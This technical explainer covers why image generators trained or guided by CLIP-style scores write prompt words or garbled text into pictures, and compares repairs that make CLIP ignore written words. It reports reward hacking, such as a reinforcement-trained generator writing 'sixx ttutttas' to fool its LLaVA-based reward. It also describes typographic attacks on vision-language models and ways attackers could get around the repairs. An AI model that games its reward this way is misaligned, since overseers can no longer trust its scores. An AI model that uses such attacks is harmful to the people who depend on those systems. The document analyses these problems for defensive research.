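CLIP-guided generators write the prompt into the picture because the written words can raise the CLIP score about as much as drawing what the prompt describes. The clearest examples come from one-word prompts and from generators built in 2021 and 2022. In 2026, some generators trained on automatic scores still add unrequested text to their images, although the best-described recent case is garbled lettering, not a copy of the prompt.

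### One picture in VQGAN-CLIP

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, made pictures from text by combining two existing networks, without training either of them further. VQGAN turns a grid of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and CLIP scores the result. The software makes each picture in these steps:

1. It starts with the latent code of an image of random pixels.
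2. VQGAN decodes the latent code into a picture.
3. The software takes many random crops of the picture, then flips, tilts, recolours or adds noise to them.
4. CLIP embeds each crop, and the software measures how far each embedding is from the prompt's embedding.
5. The software works out how a small change to each number in the latent code would affect the average distance (the gradient), and changes the numbers to reduce it.
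6. It returns to step 2. Crowson and colleagues repeated the loop 400 times per picture.

To edit an existing picture, a user starts with that picture instead of random pixels.

The distance in step 4 is the squared angle between the two embeddings, apart from a constant factor. For $K$ crops with embeddings $u_k$, a prompt embedding $t$ and a latent code of $N$ numbers $z_i$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\arccos(u_k\cdot t)\big)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

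The first term falls whenever a crop's CLIP score rises. The second keeps the latent code's numbers small, which Crowson and colleagues found made the pictures more coherent. Neither term distinguishes letters from objects.

### Why drawing the word lowers the loss

The next table compares four possible pictures for the prompt "peas". It uses the earlier approximation, which treats an embedding as a visual part plus a written part. The first two scores are invented, but they are close to the averages that Lin and colleagues measured for web images without text and for pictures of single words. The last two rows give both parts equal weight.

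| Picture | CLIP score | Squared angle |
|---|---|---|
| Peas, no lettering | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| The word "peas" on a blank background | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Peas with the word, if the two parts have a similarity of 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| Peas with the word, if the two parts are unrelated | 0.44 | 1.25 |

In this example, a picture of the word alone scores as high as a picture of the peas alone, and a picture with both scores higher than either, however much the two parts overlap. The generator can therefore add lettering even when it can draw the object well.

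At each step, the software makes a small change that raises the CLIP score, rather than comparing finished pictures. If a patch of texture looks a little like a "p", the next few steps may sharpen it into one.

A short word fits inside a small random crop, so repeating it across the picture could raise the score of many crops at once. But some of the crops are mirrored, and CLIP reads mirrored words poorly, which probably makes lettering less helpful. Crowson and colleagues didn't test how cropping or mirroring affects lettering.

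### How often the word appears

Materzyńska and colleagues generated pictures for "peas" and "police" that contained letters from the prompt. They also tried to measure how common this was by generating 1,000 pictures from real English words and 1,000 from nonsense strings, then running text-recognition software on them. They counted a picture if a detected word covered more than 10% of it and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

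They repeated the test with two altered versions of CLIP, one that mostly keeps spelling and one that mostly discards it. The version that keeps spelling produced text 25.43% more often than ordinary CLIP and 54.92% more often than the version that discards it. If these figures are percentage points, ordinary CLIP's rate was 29.49 points higher than that of the version that discards spelling, so ordinary CLIP must have produced detectable prompt letters in at least 29% of the pictures.

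This figure is rough because two shared letters is a loose test, especially for a long prompt, while the 10% rule leaves out small lettering. The figure also covers only one-word prompts.

Ordinary CLIP was more likely to produce text for nonsense strings than for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest this is because a string such as "vfnpcd" has no visual meaning. This fits the explanation above, because when no object matches the prompt, the generator can raise the score mainly by spelling it.

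Other published examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, show VQGAN-CLIP pictures for "peas", "corn" and "flower" that contain those words. When they put a learned token before each word in the prompt, the pictures contained nonsense strings instead. They write that CLIP often copies the prompt this way but give no rate.

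CLIP-guided generators may write less text into the picture when the prompt is longer, since a few legible letters match only a small part of "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh". Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 and the best of three competing systems averaged 3.3, even though the competitors were allowed the best of five pictures. So CLIP-guided generators can draw what a prompt describes, but the ratings don't measure how many pictures contained words.

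### CLIP guidance in diffusion models

At each step $t$ of removing noise, a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion predicts the next, slightly cleaner picture from the current picture $x_t$ and the prompt $c$, in the form of a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, add CLIP guidance by shifting the mean in the direction that raises the picture's match with the prompt:

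$$\hat{\mu}(x_t\mid c) = \mu(x_t\mid c) + \gamma\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance.

The gradient still favours anything that improves the match, including letters. But the first term pulls the picture towards what the diffusion model learned from its training images, and VQGAN-CLIP has nothing comparable. In effect, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by roughly $e^{\gamma f\cdot g}$. Suppose the diffusion model is 1,000 times less likely to produce a bowl of peas with large lettering than a plain one. The lettering must then add more than 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to $\gamma f\cdot g$ before the guided model is more likely to produce the lettered bowl. With stronger guidance (a larger $\gamma$), a smaller increase in $f\cdot g$ is enough.

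The early pictures in diffusion are mostly noise, and Nichol and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's public CLIP gives poor guidance because it never saw such noisy images in training. They therefore trained their own CLIP on noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. It guided the diffusion model better than the public CLIP did, without the cropping and other tricks that people had used with the public model. Small letters would be hard to make out in a noisy picture of that size, so a noise-trained CLIP may do little to encourage them in the early steps, but this is a guess.

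*GLIDE* also tested *classifier-free guidance*, which doesn't use CLIP's score. The diffusion model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. Human judges preferred the resulting pictures to the CLIP-guided ones, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption.

Classifier-free guidance is still used with current generators, including FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Classifier-free guidance removes one reason for writing the prompt into the picture, which is that doing so raises the CLIP score. A generator can still add words, such as watermarks, because its training pictures contained them.

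### Drawing from a CLIP embedding

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses CLIP differently. One network turns the prompt into a CLIP image embedding, and a second network, the decoder, generates a picture from that embedding. The decoder learned to do this from real images and their embeddings. It doesn't search for the picture with the highest CLIP score, so writing the prompt into the picture has no benefit.

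*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper that introduced the system, tested the decoder on photographs of an apple with a misleading note on it. When the note read "iPod", CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability close to 100%, but the new pictures the decoder drew from the photograph's embedding still showed apples. The decoder also didn't draw pizzas when the note read "pizza".

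The two results are compatible because zero-shot classification uses only the embedding's similarity to the candidate labels, whereas the decoder receives the whole embedding, which evidently still contained plenty of information about the apple. CLIP can therefore choose the wrong label even when its image encoder has preserved information about the object. The paper shows these pictures as examples and doesn't measure how often a written label misleads the decoder.

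### The turtles that Stable Diffusion couldn't count

Unlike CLIP guidance, which changes one picture at a time, reward training changes the generator itself. Anything the generator learns in order to raise the score can therefore appear in later pictures, even when no scoring model is running.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Stable Diffusion to follow prompts more closely. LLaVA, the vision-language model, described each generated picture, and a text-comparison measure called BERTScore then compared the description with the prompt. The more of the prompt's meaning the description contained, the higher the reward $r$. The training changed the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

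$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the finished picture and $p_\theta$ is the probability of each step that led to it. In practice, Black and colleagues compared each reward with the average for the same prompt, so steps that led to better-than-average pictures became more likely.

The reward enters this formula as a plain number, so this method doesn't need information about how LLaVA works inside, whereas VQGAN-CLIP needs CLIP's gradient to find out which pixels would look more like letters. If a few pictures happen to contain letter-like marks that improve LLaVA's description, training can make such marks more common.

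This seems to have happened when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals. Instead of drawing the right number, the generator began to write text that loosely resembled it. In one picture, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. If LLaVA relied on the writing and described six turtles, its description would match the prompt even though the picture didn't.

The appendix presents this as an example and doesn't report how often it happens. It also isn't direct evidence about CLIP scores, because LLaVA combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model that writes the description, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the error. The example shows that a generator can still be rewarded for writing text into the image when a vision-language model replaces the CLIP score.

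The lettering might also appear with prompts that weren't used in training. Black and colleagues found that other effects of reward training carried over to new animals and activities, but they didn't test whether the lettering did.

They found no general way to prevent this kind of exploitation. For their other results, they checked the saved versions of each model and used the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate. A common alternative is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may work no better than stopping training early.

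### CLIP score as a measure of prompt fidelity

Researchers often use CLIP score to measure how well a generator follows prompts. If a generator has been optimised for CLIP score, the same score can't show whether it now follows prompts better, because either a drawing of peas or the written word "peas" raises it. A second CLIP model is only a partial check, since it probably also learned to recognise written words from similar web data.

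The CLIP score can also rise when the requested object is missing, for reasons that may have nothing to do with writing in the image. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on image editing, gives an example where a user asks for sunglasses. Optimising the CLIP score raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different method did produce sunglasses but scored only 0.271, so ranking by CLIP score would have put the wrong image first. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

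Ban and colleagues provide a broader test. As a baseline, they trained FLUX.2 with an existing recipe whose main rewards were CLIP score and two CLIP-based preference models (PickScore and HPSv2). One AI judge preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's only 29% of the time, and a second did so 39.6% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the recipe also used other rewards at some stages, so we can't attribute the decline to CLIP score alone.

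There are several ways to make the measurement safer:

- **Cover the text.** If a prompt doesn't ask for text, researchers can cover any lettering and compute the masked score. In the "peas" example, covering the word would remove most of its advantage over a plain picture of peas.
- **Count the words.** *StepX-OPD* (2026) takes prompts that don't call for text and counts the pictures with any detected text, then counts those whose text repeats a word from the prompt. The second count measures the fault directly.
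- **Ask about details.** Ban and colleagues have a vision-language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each picture. This can catch a missing object that a single score hides, but the turtle example suggests that written words could mislead this kind of judge too.
- **Detect the objects.** An object detector can count turtles, provided that it doesn't respond to writing as well. Azuma and Matsui wrote wrong labels on the objects in COCO photographs and tested RegionCLIP, a detector built from CLIP. Its accuracy score fell from 65.5 to 25.0, even though they told it where the objects were.

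Human ratings are still the best check on all of these, because a person can tell whether a picture shows six turtles or only contains the words "six turtles".

### Does the fault persist in 2026?

Generators still learn to exploit the scores used to train them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPS, a preference model built on CLIP. With HPS, the reward and the aesthetic scores rose while the pictures followed their prompts less accurately. The failures the paper describes are over-saturated colours, distorted objects and duplicated limbs, not prompts written into the picture.

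They also tested whether reward models can recognise such faults. In 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing one that had visible faults with one that had none, HPS scored the better picture higher 108 times (53%), barely better than chance. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) attributes this kind of problem to rewards that combine image quality, object accuracy and layout into a single number, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. CLIP score has the same weakness.

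Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures in which their trained version of FLUX.2 had failed, and found that garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring problems. In one picture, strings of meaningless letters appeared on a napkin although the prompt asked for no text. The garbled strings don't spell out the prompt, so the cause is probably different from the one in VQGAN-CLIP. Some of the preference models the team used may give higher scores to pictures with text-like detail. One of these models was built on a vision-language model instead of CLIP.

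Their remedy was to have a vision-language model look for the fault and cancel any positive preference reward $z$ when it found one:

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the picture has the fault and 0 otherwise. A picture with unwanted text therefore gets no reward for being attractive, and a picture without text gets no extra reward for leaving it out. This veto worked much better than a separate bonus for clean pictures. With the group's own preference model, the AI judge preferred the trained generator to the original 63.5% of the time with the veto and 52.6% with the bonus. A generator trained without any check did slightly better overall, at 64.2%, so removing the fault did not by itself improve the overall result. Each result comes from a single training run.

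There is less evidence for prompt words specifically. *StepX-OPD* still describes spelling out a one-word prompt as a property of CLIP-guided methods, and cites *SpectralCLIP* (2024) as an attempt to suppress it. The incentive remains wherever CLIP score is a large part of the reward, but none of this work from 2026 isolates CLIP score as the reward and measures how much it increases prompt words in a current generator's pictures.

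### Text that the user asked for

Words in a picture aren't a fault if the prompt asks for them. Current generators can often write a shop sign or a poster title correctly, and developers train them to do so. Materzyńska and colleagues' examples include pictures for "stop sign" and "snickers", where the word belongs on the object even though the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for lettering. Counting prompt words in pictures therefore measures the fault only if the prompts are ones where no text is expected.

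Ban and colleagues found that training Ideogram 4 with rewards for other qualities could make it much worse at rendering text, so they added a reward based on text-recognition software.

A generator can also exploit a reward based on scores from text-recognition software. *GDRO* (2026) describes one that learned to make the requested words so prominent that the software gave them a perfect score, while the rest of the picture lost detail and matched the prompt less well. When people compared the text from three training methods, they mostly judged it equally accurate, although the software had scored the methods differently.

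## Can an encoder be made to ignore words, and what is lost?

Researchers can make CLIP ignore much of the text in a picture, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The main loss is the ability to read, which some uses depend on. Each repair changes either the finished embeddings, the text query, the input picture or the image encoder. This choice determines how much work it takes to apply the repair to an existing image collection.

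### A projection after the encoders

Materzyńska and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied their outputs by a learned matrix $P$, which turns 512 numbers into 256. The score becomes

$$s' = \frac{(Pu)\cdot(Pt)}{\lVert Pu\rVert\,\lVert Pt\rVert}$$

The matrix is trained on ImageNet photographs, each paired with a copy that has a random word or nonsense string written on it. Training makes the embeddings of the photograph, its altered copy and its class label more similar, and separates pairs that match only because of the writing. An extra loss term keeps the matrix close to orthogonal, so that it discards some directions without distorting the others. Without that term, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 12.9% instead of 50.4%.

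On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. It also removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to read. When CLIP was shown a picture of a real word, its chance of picking the matching text from about 20,000 words fell from 76% to 1.4%.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures can fall by more than the six points lost on ImageNet. When Azuma and Matsui tested the published matrix on ten ordinary datasets, average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 49.5%. Accuracy on photographs of car models fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. This may be because the matrix was trained only on ImageNet, whose classes don't require the model to tell similar cars apart.

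Materzyńska and colleagues also trained a matrix to do the opposite, keeping spelling and discarding the rest. The resulting embedding had only 128 numbers, but it identified words cropped from photographs almost as well as the full embedding (67.7% compared with 69.4%, choosing from 1,000 words). A similar version of the matrix labelled only 0.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly. One run of the image encoder can therefore supply both an embedding that mostly excludes spelling and one that mostly represents it.

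### A learned token in the query

Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix changes only the text prompt, adding one learned token before the class name, between "a" and "dog" in "a photo of a dog". The token is meant to change the text embedding $t$ so that $w\cdot t$ falls while $v\cdot t$ stays about the same, where $w$ and $v$ are the written and visual parts of an image embedding. The prompt then matches the written word "dog" less well but still matches a photograph of a dog.

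They trained the token on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a wrong class name written on them, and kept both encoders fixed. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first part penalises wrong labels on the altered photographs. The second penalises any change the token makes to the label probabilities on the unaltered photographs. Without the second part, average accuracy on the ten ordinary datasets was 55.4% instead of 60.9%. Using more tokens didn't help, and with three tokens that average fell to 47.3%.

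Azuma and Matsui compared their method with the projection and with PAINT, an earlier method that mixes the weights of the original image encoder with those of a copy trained on misleading text. The table also includes MirrorCLIP, a later method described below. All results are for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

| Repair | Ten ordinary datasets | The same, with wrong words added by software | Three sets with mostly photographed notes |
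|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |
| MirrorCLIP | 62.0% | 50.1% | 68.7% |

The last column gives equal weight to three sets of very different sizes. Defense-Prefix and the projection scored almost the same on the largest set, RTA-100, at 58.0% and 57.6%.

Azuma and Matsui didn't measure how the token affects reading. The image embedding still contains the written word, so a system can leave the token out when it needs to search for text in images.

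### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

CLIP reads mirrored words poorly. The data filter Flipped-CLIP relies on this fact, and Wang, Yang and colleagues use it in *CLIP in Mirror* to separate written from visual information without any training. Their method, MirrorCLIP, runs the image encoder on a picture and on its mirror image. Across ten datasets, the two embeddings had an average similarity of 0.985 for ordinary pictures and 0.823 after the researchers added words to them.

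MirrorCLIP compares the embeddings $u$ and $u'$ one component at a time. If a component changes sign, the method treats it as textual, and otherwise as visual. Let $M_t$ be 1 for the textual components and 0 for the rest, and let $M_v$ be the reverse. The two new embeddings are

$$u_{\text{visual}} = u' + u\odot M_v$$

$$u_{\text{text}} = u\odot M_t + (u-u')\odot M_v$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching components. Here is an invented example with four components:

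| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $u$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Mirrored, $u'$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Visual embedding | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Text embedding | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the second component changes sign. It is the largest part of the text embedding and the smallest part of the visual one.

The visual embedding did slightly better than ordinary CLIP on unaltered pictures, but the tests covered only object labels. A search for "an arrow pointing left" would probably return worse results, because the visual embedding mixes left and right.

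The text embedding keeps the ability to read words, which the visual embedding loses. On the three sets with mostly photographed notes, CLIP picked the written word from a list of candidates 36% of the time with its ordinary embedding, 73% with the text embedding and 5% with the visual one. MirrorCLIP needs twice as much image encoding and, like Flipped-CLIP, has trouble with words that look the same in a mirror.

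### Switching off the heads that carry words

The last kind of repair changes the image encoder. A vision transformer, the design used in most of these tests, cuts a picture into patches and represents each one with a vector called a token. An additional *class token* collects information from the patches, and its final value becomes the image embedding. In each layer, several attention heads determine how much the class token takes from each patch.

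In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers where written words reach the class token. They trained linear probes on the class token after each layer to identify either the object or the written word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually, while accuracy for words rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99%.

They then scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. For this they used 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and added words at the bottom centre of each. If $A_j(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $j$ of picture $x$ through a given head, the head's score is

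$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}} A_j(x)}{\sum_{j} A_j(x)}$$

The fraction measures how much of a head's attention to patches falls on the added words. Most heads showed no preference for that area, but a few in the second half of the network scored far higher.

A high score doesn't prove that a head carries the words onward, so Dyslexify tests the heads one at a time:

1. It starts with the highest-scoring head and switches it off, along with any heads already selected.
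2. It measures accuracy on labelled photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with and without wrong words on them.
3. If accuracy on the photographs with wrong words doesn't improve, it skips the head.
4. If that accuracy does improve and ordinary accuracy is still less than one point below the original, it adds the head to the selected set.
5. It stops when a head would push the ordinary loss to one point or more, or after ten skips in a row.

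The method switches off (*ablates*) a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The patch tokens and the model's weights don't change. Hufe and colleagues also forced the selected heads to attend more or less to the patches. The effect of the written words rose and fell with this attention, which is good evidence that these heads carry information about the words to the class token.

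The table shows results for five OpenCLIP models. In the reading test, the model has to match a cropped picture of a word to one of a short list of candidates.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with wrong words | Wrong words blurred instead | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
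| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 22.06% refers to ViT-G, which improved by 22.06 percentage points. No model lost more than 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs, but ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food.

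After the repair, wrong words still lowered every model's accuracy, and the three largest models could still recognise more than half of the words in the reading test.

For the blurring column, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture, blurred the text it found, and used the original encoder. This beat Dyslexify with all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no work after the heads have been selected. The test used three common fonts, so a detector might do less well with handwriting or unusual lettering.

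Dyslexify needs labelled pictures but no gradient-based training. Hufe and colleagues could run it on models with more than a billion parameters using a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. On a faster card, it took about an hour for ViT-B, compared with four hours for Defense-Prefix. The two methods took about the same time for ViT-L.

### The skin-lesion test

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a skin lesion classifier based on ViT-L. They selected the heads using ISIC2019, a collection of skin images labelled benign or malignant, and added misleading labels to the images.

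| Collection | Original model | Original model, misleading text | Repaired model, misleading text | Repaired model, no added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

The repair recovered most of the loss on the two binary tasks, but less than a third of it on HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses. ISIC2019 includes images from BCN20k and HAM10k, so the tests on these datasets aren't fully independent. The experiment shows that a specialised medical model can still be sensitive to words, but not how often clinical images carry a misleading label.

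### Finding the heads without labels

Liu and colleagues developed a way to find such heads without class labels. For each head in the last fifth of the network's layers, they used ImageNet photographs to train a dictionary of features, so that a few active features could describe the head's output for any picture.

They then collected the pictures that activated each feature most strongly and measured how similar those pictures were to one another. Pictures that activate a mallard feature look alike, while those that activate a text feature may be product labels, book covers or watermarked photographs, which have little in common besides the text. This average similarity is the feature's *Clarity Score*. The method selects heads whose average score is at least one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. In those heads, it moves all of the class token's attention from the patches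 to the class token itself.

A second version, *text attribution*, adds words to unlabelled pictures and measures how strongly each feature depends on the patches containing those words. It still needs some labels, because it uses a small set of test pictures with wrong words to choose its cut-off.

Liu and colleagues also reran Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify with the published code. The table gives the average accuracy of the same five models on the same pictures, so it is a fairer comparison than the main results from the separate papers.

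| Repair | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | PAINT's photographs | ImageNet-100 with edited-in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

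The new method beats Dyslexify by about four to five points on the two large sets, RTA-100 and the edited ImageNet pictures. On PAINT's 110 photographs, the difference is less than one picture. Hufe and colleagues published somewhat better results for Dyslexify than the rerun produced, including 72.2% on PAINT's photographs, so the real lead may be smaller.

The improvement of "up to 46.9%" in the abstract is a gain of 46.9 points for one model, ViT-H, on Materzyńska and colleagues' small set of photographs. It isn't comparable with Dyslexify's 22.06 points, which come from a different model and different pictures. On ordinary photographs, the Clarity Score version lowered ViT-bigG's accuracy by 3.3 points, more than the average loss.

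To reduce such losses, Liu and colleagues tried switching off a selected head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. This cut ViT-bigG's loss to 0.4 points but weakened the protection. They set the threshold using labelled pictures with misleading words, so this version needs labels too.

The paper does not measure how much reading ability is lost. The conditional version is unlikely to preserve much of it, because legible text is what makes these heads unusually active. It protects pictures without text, but the trade-off remains for pictures with text.

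### Matching repairs to uses

These papers mostly test object labels. The recommendations in this part are inferences from how each repair works, except where a test is mentioned.

The owner of an image search engine first needs to know what happens to the stored embeddings:

| Repair | Change to an existing index |
|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | None, because only the query changes |
| Projection | Multiply each stored embedding by the matrix |
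| MirrorCLIP | Run the encoder on each mirrored picture and combine the result with the stored embedding |
| Dyslexify or label-free head suppression | Run the altered encoder on every picture again |

Azuma and Matsui count the need to update stored image features as a disadvantage of the projection. The update takes little computation, though, because it doesn't require the original pictures. The engine could even leave the embeddings unchanged, since $(Pu)\cdot(Pt) = u\cdot(P^{\top}Pt)$, and transform only the query, storing one extra number per picture, the length $\lVert Pu\rVert$. Re-encoding every picture with an altered encoder takes more computation. At 1,000 pictures a second, 100 million pictures would take about 28 hours.

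**Photo search.** A general photo search could keep two embeddings of each picture, using one that ignores written words for "cat" and one that captures them for "a poster that says cat". MirrorCLIP supplies both. So do the two projections, which together need only 384 numbers per picture instead of the original 512, but they are less attractive because they perform worse on ordinary photographs. The engine would still have to determine which kind of search the user wants, or combine the two scores with a small weight for text, as the best simple system in Mafla and colleagues' tests did.

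Defense-Prefix is the easiest repair to try on an existing search engine, but it was trained with class names in fixed templates, so it isn't obvious where to put its token in a query such as "my dog on the beach last summer". Azuma and Matsui found that the token worked almost as well at the beginning of a template as before the class name, and much less well at the end, so the beginning is a sensible place to start testing.

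For product search, shops should generally keep an encoder that can read product names. Switching off text heads would probably also remove much of the benefit that Jenq and Shen got from drawing titles on product photographs.

In meme moderation, an encoder that ignores words would need a separate text reader, because the words may be the harmful part. Kumar and Nandakumar's test with covered text suggests this pairing can work when the transcript is correct. If the transcript is missing or wrong, the system has no other source for the words.

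The repairs suit object labelling best, because a note beside a clock doesn't change the clock's correct label. They also suit the skin-lesion model, provided that nobody relies on it to read markings in the image.

**Choosing training data.** Data selection could use a repaired encoder to compute the CLIP score instead of masking text in the images. This would not require a text detector, but the score might still give some credit for words in the image that match the caption. The repaired ViT-bigG, for instance, recognised 54% of the words in the reading test.

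For any of these uses, blurring the text is the baseline that other methods need to beat. An engineer could embed each picture once as it is and once with its text blurred, which gives one embedding that reflects the words and one that doesn't, without changing the model.

### Complete systems and informed attackers

None of these five papers tests a repair inside a complete search, data-filtering or moderation system. The closest test, of the data filter Flipped-CLIP, measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to misleading words.

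Researchers have run some tests of the repairs in other complete systems. Azuma and Matsui tested the object detector RegionCLIP on mislabelled objects. Adding the token raised its accuracy score from 25.0 to 41.0, which recovered less than half of the loss. When the detector had to find the objects itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4. Materzyńska and colleagues generated pictures with VQGAN using the projection that discards spelling, and close to 0% of the pictures contained detectable prompt words.

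Results for vision-language models are weaker. Many of these models use the patch tokens as well as the class token, so text in the image can still affect their answers after Dyslexify is applied. Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads for all tokens in several such models and asked questions about pictures with misleading words. Accuracy rose by about one to two points for the Gemma and Qwen models they tested and barely changed for InternVL. With one Gemma model, switching off random heads worked about as well on the two easier sets of questions. A repair that adds 20 points to CLIP's labelling accuracy may therefore do little for a chatbot or a system that answers from retrieved pictures.

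The papers also provide little evidence about attackers who know which repair is in use. Such an attacker could try thousands of words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work, much as Qraitem and colleagues did with logos. Hufe and colleagues argue that testing against these attackers isn't feasible because they can't use gradients to optimise a written word, but this kind of search doesn't need gradients.

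Each repair suggests a possible attack. Against MirrorCLIP, an attacker could write the word backwards, which would make the mirrored copy the readable one. Wang and colleagues found that the mirrored embedding alone gave no benefit when they mirrored the test pictures first. They add part of the original embedding to make the method more robust, but by their formula the readable copy still contributes to the result.

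Liu and colleagues found that selecting heads to suppress with scrambled letters gave nearly the same heads as with real words in a small model, and broadly similar ones in a larger model. Changing the word or the font may therefore not be enough to avoid the selected heads. Heavily warped or very faint lettering might avoid them, and Liu and colleagues name both as plausible attacks that their tests don't cover.
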